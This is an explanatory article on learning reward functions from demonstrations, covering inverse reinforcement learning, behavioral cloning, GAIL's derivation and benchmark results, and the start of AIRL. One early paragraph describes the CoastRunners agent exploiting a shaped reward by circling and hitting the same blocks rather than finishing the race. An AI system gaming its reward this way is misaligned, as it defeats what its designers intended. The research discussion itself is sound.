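# Learning reward functions from demonstrations with deep networks, 2016–2019

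## Reward functions, demonstrations and deep reinforcement learning in 2016

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number, normally computed by a function that a programmer writes. This function is easy to write for some tasks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of chess, where a win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Nobody has a comparable formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, although most people could demonstrate either. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses demonstrations to infer a reward function that would explain them. The idea dates from 1998, and for most of its history it depended on hand-picked descriptions of the task and a known model of the environment. Between 2016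 and 2019, researchers used deep neural networks to remove much of this dependence.

### The Markov decision process

The usual formal model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). For a simulated legged robot learning to run, the state s consists of the angles and speeds of its joints and the height and tilt of its body. At each step, the agent chooses an action a, here the torques that the motors apply to the joints. The physics of the simulation then determines the next state through a probability P(s′ | s, a), called the dynamics, which depends only on the current state and action (this is the "Markov" part). A reward function r(s, a) scores each step. It might add points for forward speed and subtract some for effort.

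A policy π(a | s) is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network: the numbers that describe the state go in, and torques, or probabilities over torques, come out. One attempt at the task, from the starting pose until the robot falls or time runs out, is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often with a discount on later ones:

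G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 37% of the same reward now. The value of an action in a given state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and follows its policy afterwards. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Deep Network Solutions for Learning Control in Robotics*, describe robot tasks in these terms, and they note that some work minimizes a cost instead, which is the reward with its sign reversed.

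### Rewards written by hand

A rough reward may be enough to make a simulated robot run, but a reward for driving in traffic is harder to design. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) consider a car that has to merge into a congested freeway. A designer might assign +1 to an action that narrows the difference in speed between the merging car and its neighbor near the junction, and −1 to one that widens it. This reward captures one aspect of a good merge but leaves out the distances to the cars in front and behind. Each term the designer adds must be weighted against all the others, which usually takes a lot of trial and error.

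A badly chosen reward can also teach the wrong task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly, but the agent received reward for hitting green blocks along the track. This was reward shaping, extra reward meant to guide an agent toward its goal. As DeepMind (2020) later explained, it changed the optimal policy to going in circles and hitting the same blocks over and over. The learning algorithm worked correctly, since it found a policy with a high return.

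### Behavioral cloning and compounding errors

The simplest way to learn a task that people can demonstrate is to copy them. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states, with or without the actions, from someone or something doing the task. Behavioral cloning treats each recorded state as an input and the demonstrator's action as the correct answer, and trains a policy on these pairs by supervised learning. It needs no reward function and no practice in the environment. *Imitation Learning* (Zheng, Verma and colleagues, 2022) lists ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon project that used a neural network to steer a land vehicle, among the earliest well-known examples of learning from demonstrations.

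Cloning can fail because a policy's actions determine which states it encounters next. Suppose the cloned robot puts a foot down slightly wrong. Its body tilts in a way that never occurred in the recordings, because the demonstrator never made that mistake. The network has no example to follow, so its next action is likely to be worse, and the robot drifts further from anything it has seen until it falls.

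In the worst case, a cloned policy never recovers from its first error. If it errs with probability ε at each step while in states like those in the demonstrations, the expected number of wrong steps over T steps is then about εT²/2, provided εT is small. If errors stayed isolated, it would be εT. With an error probability of 1 in 10,000 and an episode of 1,000 steps, that is about 50 wrong steps instead of 0.1. Real policies often recover from small errors, so 50 is a high estimate, but the calculation shows why a clone can score very well on the recorded states and still fail at the task.

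Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, conclude that behavioral cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data. In DAgger, an earlier remedy, the learner acts, the demonstrator supplies the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner is retrained on the enlarged dataset. This works as long as the demonstrator remains available. Ho and Ermon considered a stricter setting, where the learner gets a fixed set of recordings and cannot ask the demonstrator for more.

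### Inverse reinforcement learning as Russell and Ng posed it

IRL first infers a reward function from the demonstrations, and ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximize that reward. Because the learner practices in the environment, its training includes the consequences of its own mistakes, and it can learn to correct them.

Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. According to Arora and Doshi, he argued that a reward function transfers to new circumstances better than a policy does. A slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the dynamics, can make a learned policy useless, but the reward function still describes what the demonstrator wanted. For the robot, torques that suit one leg length may topple a body with shorter legs, but the goal "run forward without wasting effort" applies to both. Russell also wanted to use reward learning to model human and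 animal behavior, whose rewards nobody can observe directly.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. Their paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterizes the set of all reward functions that would make a given behavior optimal in an MDP whose reward function is unknown. Two of its three algorithms require the demonstrator's entire policy, while the third handles the more realistic case where only a finite set of recorded trajectories is available.

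Many reward functions can explain the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration because it makes every policy optimal, and less trivial rewards can fit too. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from other policies. According to Arora and Doshi, one version maximizes the difference between the value of the best action and that of the next-best action, summed over all states, with a preference for small rewards. Linear programming can solve this problem efficiently.

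Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), assumed that the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of known features:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

A feature φ is a measurement that someone thinks might matter, such as whether a car has just collided with another. If the learner's policy accumulates the same average total of every feature as the demonstrations do, it earns the same return as the demonstrator whatever the weights w are. The learner can therefore match the demonstrator's performance without finding the true weights. This is enough to produce a good driver, but it doesn't reveal what the demonstrator cared about.

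### The maximum-entropy model

Methods that look for the widest margin treat the demonstrator as a clear winner who must beat every alternative. Actual demonstrators are inconsistent and sometimes make mistakes, and they respond to things that the features leave out. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), replaced the contest with a probability model. Write τ for a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in an episode, and R(τ) for its return. In its simplest form the model supposes that the demonstrator produces τ with probability

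p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all possible trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely. A trajectory whose return is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely, and one whose return is higher by 5 is about 148 times as likely. The demonstrator is thus usually close to optimal, and bad blunders are exponentially rarer than small ones.

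The name comes from one derivation of the formula. Many distributions over trajectories reproduce the average feature totals in the demonstrations. The formula gives the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread out and adds the fewest assumptions beyond matching those averages.

The assumption buys a good deal. A stumble in the recordings no longer contradicts the model, since it is merely improbable. A reward of zero stops being an acceptable answer for skilled behavior, because it would make running and falling over equally likely. (Other ambiguities survive.) And the search for a reward becomes a maximum-likelihood problem, in which one adjusts the weights until the recorded trajectories are as probable as possible. For a weighted sum of features, the direction of each adjustment is simply

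average feature totals in the demonstrations − expected feature totals under the current reward

If the robot travels farther in the demonstrations than the model predicts, the weight on forward speed increases. The updates stop when the predictions match the demonstrations. The problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a worse local solution.

The formula suits deterministic environments. When the dynamics are random, a high return may be due to luck, and Rawat and Rust point out that the 2008 version is then biased towards risk. Ziebart corrected this in 2010 with maximum causal entropy IRL, which counts only the randomness in the policy's choices. Ho and Ermon built on the corrected version.

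### Why classic IRL was expensive

Each iteration of maximum-entropy IRL begins by solving the MDP with the current reward weights, working backwards to find the value of every action in every state and hence a policy. The algorithm then runs that policy forward to compute the expected feature totals, compares them with the demonstrations and changes the weights a little. The first step is a complete reinforcement-learning problem that the algorithm has to solve again for every update of the reward. Arora and Doshi find that this step dominates the running time of each iteration.

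The computation is manageable on a small grid of states but not for the robot. If 12 numbers describe the body and the algorithm divides each into only 10 levels, there are 10¹² states, and the number of operations in a single sweep of the standard method grows with the square of the number of states. The solver also needs the dynamics P in advance. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) observe in *Guided Cost Learning* that neither perfect knowledge of the dynamics nor an efficient solver is available for complex robots.

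People also had to design the features by hand. Finn and colleagues list examples from earlier work: the distance of a table-tennis ball from the opponent's elbow, indicators for collisions and for driving on the grass, and a signal that a ball has landed in a cup. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known helicopter project that inferred an expert operator's preferences over 24 features. With IRL, designers no longer had to write the reward function, but they still had to write its features, and IRL could not infer a missing feature from any number of demonstrations.

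*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) had already replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, though Finn and colleagues remark that such networks had so far been applied only to small, synthetic problems. Their own method, guided cost learning, updates the reward between small steps of policy training, rather than training a policy to completion for each candidate reward. It uses trajectories from the partly trained policy to estimate Z as the average of exp(R(τ)) / q(τ), where q(τ) is the probability that the current policy would produce τ. Because these trajectories come from running the system, the method needs no prior model of the system's dynamics. Finn and colleagues used it to teach a real robot, from human demonstrations, to place a dish gently in a rack.

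### The tools of 2016

Reinforcement learning had meanwhile become much more capable. Deep Q-networks, published in 2015, learned to play Atari games from screen pixels. Tai and colleagues credit them as the first to make large-scale reinforcement learning with deep convolutional networks stable. Robot torques vary continuously, so for robots researchers more often train the policy network directly with a policy gradient. They run the policy, then adjust the network's weights to make actions followed by high returns more probable.

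Estimates of that gradient are noisy, and one overlarge step can ruin a good policy. Trust-region policy optimization (TRPO), from 2015, limits each step so that the new policy's action probabilities stay close to the old ones. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over the states the policy has visited. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from 2017, limits policy changes to much the same effect with simpler computation. It takes the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one and clips it, so that moving the ratio outside a narrow band does not improve the training objective.

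Generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014, came from work on images. A generator network produces samples, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real data. The generator is trained to make the discriminator misclassify its samples. By 2016 the technique had produced strong models of natural images.

Agents could practice in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that computes how jointed bodies move and make contact, and runs fast enough for millions of practice steps. OpenAI Gym, released in 2016, gave simulated robots and Atari games a common interface, so different groups could test their algorithms on the same tasks. A program sends an action through the interface and gets back the next state and a reward.

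### Four works, 2016 to 2019

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon published in June 2016, trains a policy against a discriminator until the policy's behavior matches the demonstrator's, without first recovering a reward. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), from 2017, draws on GAIL and the theory of reward shaping, according to *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and aims to learn a reward that others can reuse when the environment changes. DeepMind's *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) set out a research agenda in which a network learns a reward from a person's feedback and reinforcement learning is used separately to train an agent to achieve it. The agenda includes inverse reinforcement learning as one of several approaches to learning the reward. T-REX, from 2019, learns a reward from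 demonstrations ranked by quality and uses it to train a policy that can outperform the best of them.

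## GAIL and the matching of expert behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) produces a cost function (a negative reward), which reinforcement learning must turn into a policy before a robot can use it. Ho and Ermon observed that researchers often judged IRL algorithms by how well this final policy performed. If the policy is all that anyone wants, learning the cost function first seems to add unnecessary computation. Ho and Ermon therefore worked out which policy the two stages together would produce, and designed an algorithm that searches for that policy directly.

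### Occupancy measures

The derivation describes a policy by the situations it brings about. The occupancy measure of a policy π is

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

which is the discounted frequency with which an agent following π finds itself in state s and takes action a there. The entries add up to 1/(1 − γ), and dividing by that total turns them into a probability distribution. Write ρ_E for the occupancy measure of the demonstrator, whom Ho and Ermon call the expert.

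The expected total cost of a policy is Σ ρ_π(s, a) c(s, a), which is linear in ρ_π. Each valid occupancy measure also belongs to exactly one policy, because dividing ρ(s, a) by its sum over all actions in state s gives the probability of action a in that state. A problem about policies can therefore be rewritten as a problem about occupancy measures, which is much easier to handle mathematically.

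A cloned policy may nearly match the expert's action probabilities in the states the expert visited, but if it drifts into states the expert never entered and spends its time there, its occupancy measure will be far from the expert's.

### From inverse reinforcement learning to matching

Ho and Ermon allowed the cost to be any function of state and action, with no hand-picked features. With that much freedom IRL can easily overfit a finite set of demonstrations, so they added a regularizer ψ(c), a convex penalty that makes some cost functions less acceptable than others. Regularized IRL chooses the cost function c that maximizes

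−ψ(c) + min over π of [ −H(π) + Σ ρ_π c ] − Σ ρ_E c

Here H(π) is the causal entropy, the discounted total randomness of the policy's choices. The middle term is the lowest value of cost minus entropy that any policy could achieve, and the last term is the expert's cost. The maximization therefore favors a cost function that gives the expert a low cost and every other policy a high one. Reinforcement learning with this c then finds the policy that minimizes −H(π) + Σ ρ_π c.

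The two stages turn out to be halves of one game. Let

L(π, c) = −H(π) − ψ(c) + Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E) c

One player picks c to make L large, and the other picks π to make it small. IRL finds the first player's best choice, and reinforcement learning finds the second player's reply. Because L is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in c, it makes no difference which player moves first, and the two choices form a saddle point from which neither player can improve alone. So one can let the policy go first:

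min over π of { −H(π) + max over c of [ Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E) c − ψ(c) ] }

The inner maximum has a name in convex analysis. It is the convex conjugate of ψ, written ψ∗, evaluated at the difference ρ_π − ρ_E. The policy that comes out of IRL followed by reinforcement learning is therefore the one that minimizes

−H(π) + ψ∗(ρ_π − ρ_E)

The cost function has dropped out. What remains is an instruction to match the expert's occupancy measure while staying reasonably random, and the regularizer determines how the mismatch counts. (The proof covers finite sets of states and actions. The algorithm runs in continuous ones, where the result serves as a guide.)

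Suppose ψ is constant, so that no cost function is penalized more than another. If the learner visits some state-action pair more often than the expert does, the inner maximum is infinite, because c can be made arbitrarily large there. The same is true if the learner visits a pair less often than the expert, because c can be made arbitrarily negative. The objective is therefore finite only if the learner visits every state-action pair exactly as often as the expert does.

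In this case the cost function is a dual variable. It assigns a cost to each state-action pair so that a learner minimizing cost minus entropy ends up with the expert's frequencies. Take a task with one state and two actions, in which the expert chooses the first action 80% of the time. Up to a constant, the costs are the negative natural logarithms of the expert's frequencies, which are −log 0.8 = 0.22 for the first action and −log 0.2 = 1.61 for the second. Ho and Ermon point out that classic IRL, which runs a full round of reinforcement learning for every adjustment of the costs, is a form of dual ascent, a procedure that works well only when the inner problem is easy.

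### A regularizer that becomes a classifier

Exact matching is impractical when the expert's occupancy measure must be estimated from recordings. Four trajectories of 50 steps contain at most 200 distinct state-action pairs, a tiny fraction of those a robot could visit. The estimated frequency of almost every pair is therefore zero, and a learner that must match these estimates exactly must avoid every state missing from the recordings. The optimization also has one constraint for every state-action pair, which is far too many to handle.

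One remedy is to shrink the set of cost functions. Ho and Ermon show that apprenticeship learning in the style of Abbeel and Ng is a special case of their formula, in which ψ is zero for weighted sums of a few features and infinite for everything else. Such methods scale to large problems. But a learner can do as well as the expert on every allowed cost function and still behave differently, unless one of those functions explains the expert's behavior.

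Their own regularizer permits any cost function that is negative everywhere. Its penalty is the average, over the expert's state-action pairs, of

g(c) = −c − log(1 − eᶜ)

This penalty rises steeply as the cost c of the expert's actions approaches its upper limit of zero. It has a minimum of 1.39 at c = log 0.5 and reaches 2.45 at c = −0.1.

The formula looks arbitrary until one writes the cost as c = log D, where D lies between 0 and 1. Then g(c) equals −log D − log(1 − D), and the contribution of a single state-action pair to the inner maximum becomes

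(ρ_π − ρ_E) log D + ρ_E [log D + log(1 − D)] = ρ_π log D + ρ_E log(1 − D)

The right-hand side is the log-likelihood of a classifier that receives state-action pairs from both sources and assigns each a probability D that it came from the learner. The search for a worst-case cost function has become the training of a discriminator, as in a generative adversarial network. (GAIL's D is high for the learner's pairs. Some later papers use the opposite convention.)

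For any policy, the best discriminator is D = ρ_π / (ρ_π + ρ_E). With this discriminator, the objective equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, up to a constant. This divergence is the sum of each distribution's Kullback–Leibler divergence from their average. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, and it stays finite when one has no probability where the other has some, so a state–action pair missing from one of them no longer rules out a policy.

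Finite data would still cause problems if D could be any function. In a continuous state space, the learner's recorded state-action pairs almost never coincide with the expert's, so an unrestricted classifier could separate the two samples perfectly. In practice, D is a modest neural network that takes one gradient step at a time and gives similar values to similar pairs.

### The algorithm

GAIL starts with randomly initialized policy and discriminator networks. In each iteration, it runs the current policy in the environment and records the trajectories. It then updates the discriminator with one gradient step, which raises the discriminator's output D(s, a) on the learner's state-action pairs and lowers it on the expert's. Finally, it improves the policy with one TRPO step, using log D(s, a) as the cost and, optionally, an entropy bonus weighted by λ.

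*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) explains that GAIL's policy receives a reward for confusing the discriminator and learns from it by ordinary reinforcement learning. The generator in an image GAN can learn directly from the discriminator's gradient, but GAIL's policy cannot, because the states that follow its actions depend on the environment, and GAIL has no model of the environment to differentiate.

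The policy step evaluates an action by the sum of log D from that moment on, which is how GAIL deals with compounding errors. A misplaced foot may itself receive a low log D, but if a fall follows, the discriminator can easily classify the state-action pairs from the fall as the learner's, and their high log D counts against the action that led to it.

The one-state task shows the mechanism in numbers. The expert chooses the two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the untrained learner with 0.5 and 0.5. The best discriminator gives

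D(first) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.8) = 0.385

D(second) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.714

and the costs are log 0.385 = −0.96 and log 0.714 = −0.34. The first action is cheaper, so the policy step makes it more probable, as it should. The Jensen–Shannon divergence at this point is about 0.10.

If the learner overshoots to 0.9 and 0.1, the discriminator's values change to 0.529 and 0.333 and the costs to −0.64 and −1.10. The second action now has the lower cost, so the policy moves back. When the learner reaches 0.8 and 0.2, D is 0.5 for both actions. Both then have a cost of −0.69, so the cost no longer distinguishes between them.

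### Whether GAIL learns a reward

The cost in this example guides a learner that is still improving. Which action has the lower cost depends on whether the learner is above or below 80%, and by the end of training both actions have the same cost. A new policy trained to completion on the discriminator from the first iteration, with no entropy bonus, would choose the first action every time, which the expert doesn't do. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) makes the general point that matching occupancy measures does not guarantee that the expert's behavior is optimal under the discriminator's reward. Using the discriminator from the last iteration is no better, since every policy is optimal under a constant cost.

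For this reason, *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) calls GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward and gives the discriminator in its own method, AIRL, a different form. In a footnote, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) also does not classify GAIL fully as IRL, because GAIL does not recover the reward function.

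Others describe GAIL as reward learning, with good reason. By construction, GAIL seeks the policy that reinforcement learning would find after regularized IRL, so it can be said to perform IRL implicitly. *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence* (2020) presents GAIL as a way to learn the reward function and the policy jointly, where the reward is the function that best separates expert from learner. The definition of IRL has also shifted in this direction. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the task as recovering a reward whose optimal policy, with a bonus for randomness, imitates the expert, whether or not the expert had that same reward.

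Much of the disagreement depends on the entropy bonus. The proposition about IRL followed by reinforcement learning gives entropy a weight of 1. With λ = 1, the one-state learner settles at probabilities of roughly 0.61 and 0.39, a compromise between imitation and randomness. The discriminator's output then stays away from 0.5, the costs are about −0.84 and −0.41, and a new learner trained on these fixed costs with the same bonus would reach the same probabilities. The costs are therefore a genuine reward for the policy GAIL has learned, though a poor one for the expert's. As λ shrinks, the imitation improves and the difference between the costs fades. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on eight of their nine tasks. In that setting, a perfectly successful run leaves a flat cost function. With any entropy bonus, the best policy under a flat cost is to act at random, so the cost function fails even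 the definition of 2026.

The implicit IRL therefore describes which policy GAIL converges to, but GAIL does not produce a reusable reward function. In practice, training stops before the learner matches the expert perfectly, so the final discriminator retains some preferences, which reflect the remaining differences between the expert and that particular learner. Training also does not determine the discriminator's values on state-action pairs that neither of them visits, and a robot with a different body or on a different floor would visit many such pairs.

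### The original experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Three were small problems from the older literature: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot) and driving an underpowered car up a hill. The other six ran in MuJoCo. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target, and in the other five, a body learns to move forward. The largest task, Humanoid, has 376 numbers describing its state and 17 describing its action.

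Ho and Ermon created simulated experts by training a policy with TRPO on each task's true cost function. They gave the learners only recordings of the experts' behavior, in trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs each, and scored the results with the true cost. They compared GAIL with behavioral cloning and with two apprenticeship-learning methods that use weighted sums of features. Feature expectation matching (FEM) follows Abbeel and Ng, while game-theoretic apprenticeship learning (GTAL) minimizes the learner's excess cost on whichever single feature is worst. All four methods trained policy networks with two hidden layers of 100 units, and GAIL, FEM and GTAL used the same amount of interaction with the environment.

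These are the average scores of the policies on the MuJoCo tasks, for the smallest and largest sets of demonstrations. Higher is better, and Ho and Ermon did not report FEM on Reacher.

| Task | Trajectories | Random policy | Cloning | FEM | GAIL | Expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −282 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | −282 | 3,719 | 502 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
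| Hopper | 4 | 14 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 25 | 14 | 3,384 | 3,331 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Walker | 4 | 1 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Walker | 25 | 1 | 1,599 | 4,368 | 6,832 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 | −70 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Ant | 25 | −70 | 3,236 | −5,122 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 123 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
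| Reacher | 4 | −43.2 | −11.0 | – | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −43.2 | −4.8 | – | −8.3 | −4.1 |

GAIL scored at least 0.7 in nearly every setting on the five locomotion tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. With four trajectories, about 200 recorded actions, it matched the expert on HalfCheetah and Hopper, where the cloned policies had learned almost nothing. On Humanoid it matched the expert with every dataset, while cloning stayed below 60% even with 240 trajectories. GAIL's average score on Humanoid was higher than the expert's, but the expert's scores had a standard deviation of 1,751 across runs, so the difference isn't evidence that GAIL surpassed the expert. FEM did well on Hopper but worse than random on Ant, which fits the argument that a restricted cost function works only when its features suit the task.

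Behavioral cloning was more data-efficient than GAIL on Reacher. With four trajectories, GAIL did worse than a random policy, while cloning came reasonably close to the expert. The two were about equal with 11 trajectories, and cloning was ahead with 18. Adding an entropy bonus helped GAIL somewhat. With a bonus weight of λ = 0.01 and 18 trajectories, GAIL scored −5.0, almost the same as cloning.

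Ho and Ermon write that GAIL outperformed all three baselines on the small classic tasks, but their scores include several ties on the cart and pole. FEM also scored slightly higher on the car task with 1, 4 and 10 trajectories, although the gaps are far smaller than the spread. More importantly, they averaged over seven training runs only on the classic tasks and Reacher. For the locomotion tasks, the reported spread comes from 50 test episodes and does not include variation between training runs. Cloning on Walker scored 5,947 with 11 trajectories and 1,264 with 18, and more data should not make a method that much worse. Single runs can evidently differ by this much, though GAIL's lead on Humanoid is too large and consistent to be explained this way.

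### Rare failures and unstable training

A policy can have a good average return even if it occasionally does very badly. In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) trained GAIL on five of the MuJoCo tasks, with the same experts and numbers of demonstrations and iterations that had given Ho and Ermon their best results. They then looked at the worst tenth of 50 test episodes. On Humanoid, these episodes had an average return of 1,299 for GAIL and 4,591 for the expert. On Hopper the figures were 1,348 and 2,675, and GAIL was also worse on HalfCheetah and Reacher. Walker was the exception, with 3,359 for GAIL and 2,311 for the expert.

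GAIL's objective gives little protection against such failures. A policy that falls in one episode out of twenty has almost the same occupancy measure as one that never falls, particularly if the fall ends the episode early and contributes few state-action pairs. Santara and colleagues added a term to the objective that penalizes the average cost of the worst tenth of trajectories, as measured by the discriminator. This raised the worst-tenth return to 4,640 on Humanoid and 3,728 on Hopper, and improved results on the other three tasks.

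With 50 test episodes, though, the worst tenth is five episodes, and not every GAIL policy has a bad tail. Ho and Ermon's Humanoid policy, trained on 240 trajectories, had a standard deviation of only 61 over 50 episodes. A single episode with a return near 1,300 would have raised it above 1,200. The two groups may have run their policies differently, but a likely explanation is that GAIL trains well only some of the time.

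*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes a line of refinements and alternatives that aim to make GAIL more stable and more widely applicable. Ho and Ermon had suggested starting from a cloned policy to reduce the amount of interaction with the environment that GAIL needs. In the experiments of *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning* (2020), policies initialized this way collapsed once GAIL training began and never reached peak performance. Combining cloning with GAIL in a single method worked better than this initialization, and the combined method learned up to ten times faster than GAIL alone.

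### When adversarial imitation beats cloning

GAIL's success with so few demonstrations puzzled theorists for some years. A handful of trajectories gives a very poor estimate of the expert's occupancy measure, and standard analyses bounded the learner's error by the error in that estimate. In *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) explained the success by the structure of the tasks. In locomotion and many Atari games, a wrong action leads to a bad state, such as lying on the ground, from which the agent cannot return.

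Suppose that at step 10 the learner is in a state that the recordings don't contain. A cloned policy can only extrapolate from the states in the recordings. A learner that matches occupancy measures can also use the expert's states at step 11, by finding out which action leads to one of them and which leads to a fall.

For an idealized class of such tasks, Xu and colleagues proved that the gap in return between expert and learner is at most 1 regardless of episode length, when each step earns at most 1. Their proof applies to a simplified relative of GAIL with finitely many states and a different measure of distance. The known bound for cloning grows with the square of the episode length until it reaches the largest possible gap, which is 1,000 for an episode of 1,000 steps.

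They also constructed tasks in which the advantage disappears. If no action leads from one state to another, later states carry no information about earlier choices, and the gap can again grow in proportion to episode length. Reacher is an intermediate case. No wrong movement of the arm ends the episode, so one would expect matching to help less than it does for a body that can fall.

More recent theory is more favorable to cloning. According to *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025), a 2024 analysis proved that without further assumptions, even interactive methods, in which the learner queries the expert, cannot outperform cloning in the worst case. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that the learner must be able to represent the expert's policy accurately. When the learner's network is too small for that, querying the expert can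 still help, because the expert's value function may be simpler than its policy. These results do not apply directly to GAIL, which interacts with the environment but never queries the expert, but they weaken the older assumption that cloning must fall behind as episodes get longer.

Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, analyze the setting that GAIL uses. In their account, cloning must identify the expert's policy among all candidate policies, while an adversarial learner must search a set of candidate rewards and can learn the dynamics by interacting with the environment. If the possible rewards are few and structured, the adversarial learner needs fewer demonstrations. With only one candidate reward, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations.

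The advantage can shift to cloning when the expert always takes the same action in a given state but the environment is random. Cloning only has to copy the actions, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows as 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated loss of return. The adversarial learner must estimate how often the expert ends up in each state, which depends partly on chance, and the number it needs grows as 1/ε². For a tolerance of 1%, the adversarial learner would need 100 times as many demonstrations, before accounting for the sizes of the two sets of candidates.

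Li and colleagues also reran GAIL and cloning, with 64 demonstrations and three random seeds per task. GAIL scored higher than cloning on all three tasks, with returns of 3,212 to 2,857 on Hopper, 3,777 to 2,697 on Walker2d and 1,614 to 343 on Humanoid. But the Humanoid expert scored 5,885, so GAIL reached only about 27% of the expert's return. Their own method, which learns a model of the dynamics alongside the adversarial reward, scored 5,816 on Humanoid. GAIL had matched the expert on this task in 2016, but the experts and settings differ, so the two results are not directly comparable.

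## AIRL and rewards that still work when the environment changes

A successful GAIL run produces a good policy and a discriminator that no longer scores any action above another. The policy is enough if the robot will keep doing the same task with the same body, but retraining the robot after its legs or surroundings change requires the reward itself. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) still trains a policy against a classifier, as GAIL does, but builds a reward into the classifier. The idea grew out of Finn and colleagues' guided cost learning.

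### Guided cost learning as an adversarial network

With a total cost c(τ) in place of the return, the maximum-entropy model gives a trajectory τ the probability exp(−c(τ)) / Z. In guided cost learning, each update of the cost network lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of trajectories the policy has produced. The update weights each sampled trajectory by exp(−c(τ)) / q(τ), as in the estimate of Z, so a low-cost trajectory that the policy rarely produces (a low q) counts for more. Finn and colleagues show that methods without these weights, including some earlier ones, fail to recover good cost functions.

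The estimate works best when the policy already produces trajectories in proportion to exp(−c(τ)). Guided cost learning therefore trains the policy to minimize cost minus entropy, which moves it towards that distribution. Earlier sample-based methods drew samples uniformly or from the neighborhood of the demonstrations, whereas guided cost learning adapts the policy as the cost changes. If the cost network mistakenly assigns a low cost to a useless movement, the policy soon produces it, and the next update to the network raises its cost.

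This alternation looks a lot like a generative adversarial network. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that with a suitable discriminator the two are the same algorithm. If p(τ) is the demonstrator's probability of producing a trajectory, the ideal discriminator is

D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ))

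where D is the probability that the trajectory came from the demonstrator, the opposite of GAIL's convention. An ordinary discriminator has to learn this whole fraction. But q is already available, because the policy network outputs the probability of every action it takes. (The unknown dynamics multiply p and q by the same factor and cancel.) Only p remains to be learned, and the maximum-entropy model supplies a form for it:

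D(τ) = [exp(−c(τ)) / Z] / [exp(−c(τ)) / Z + q(τ)]

The proof has three parts. First, the value of Z that minimizes the classification error is the same weighted estimate that guided cost learning uses. Second, with that Z, the gradient of the classification error with respect to the cost network equals the gradient of the maximum-entropy objective. Third, a policy that maximizes log D − log(1 − D) minimizes cost minus entropy. Training this discriminator is therefore a form of IRL.

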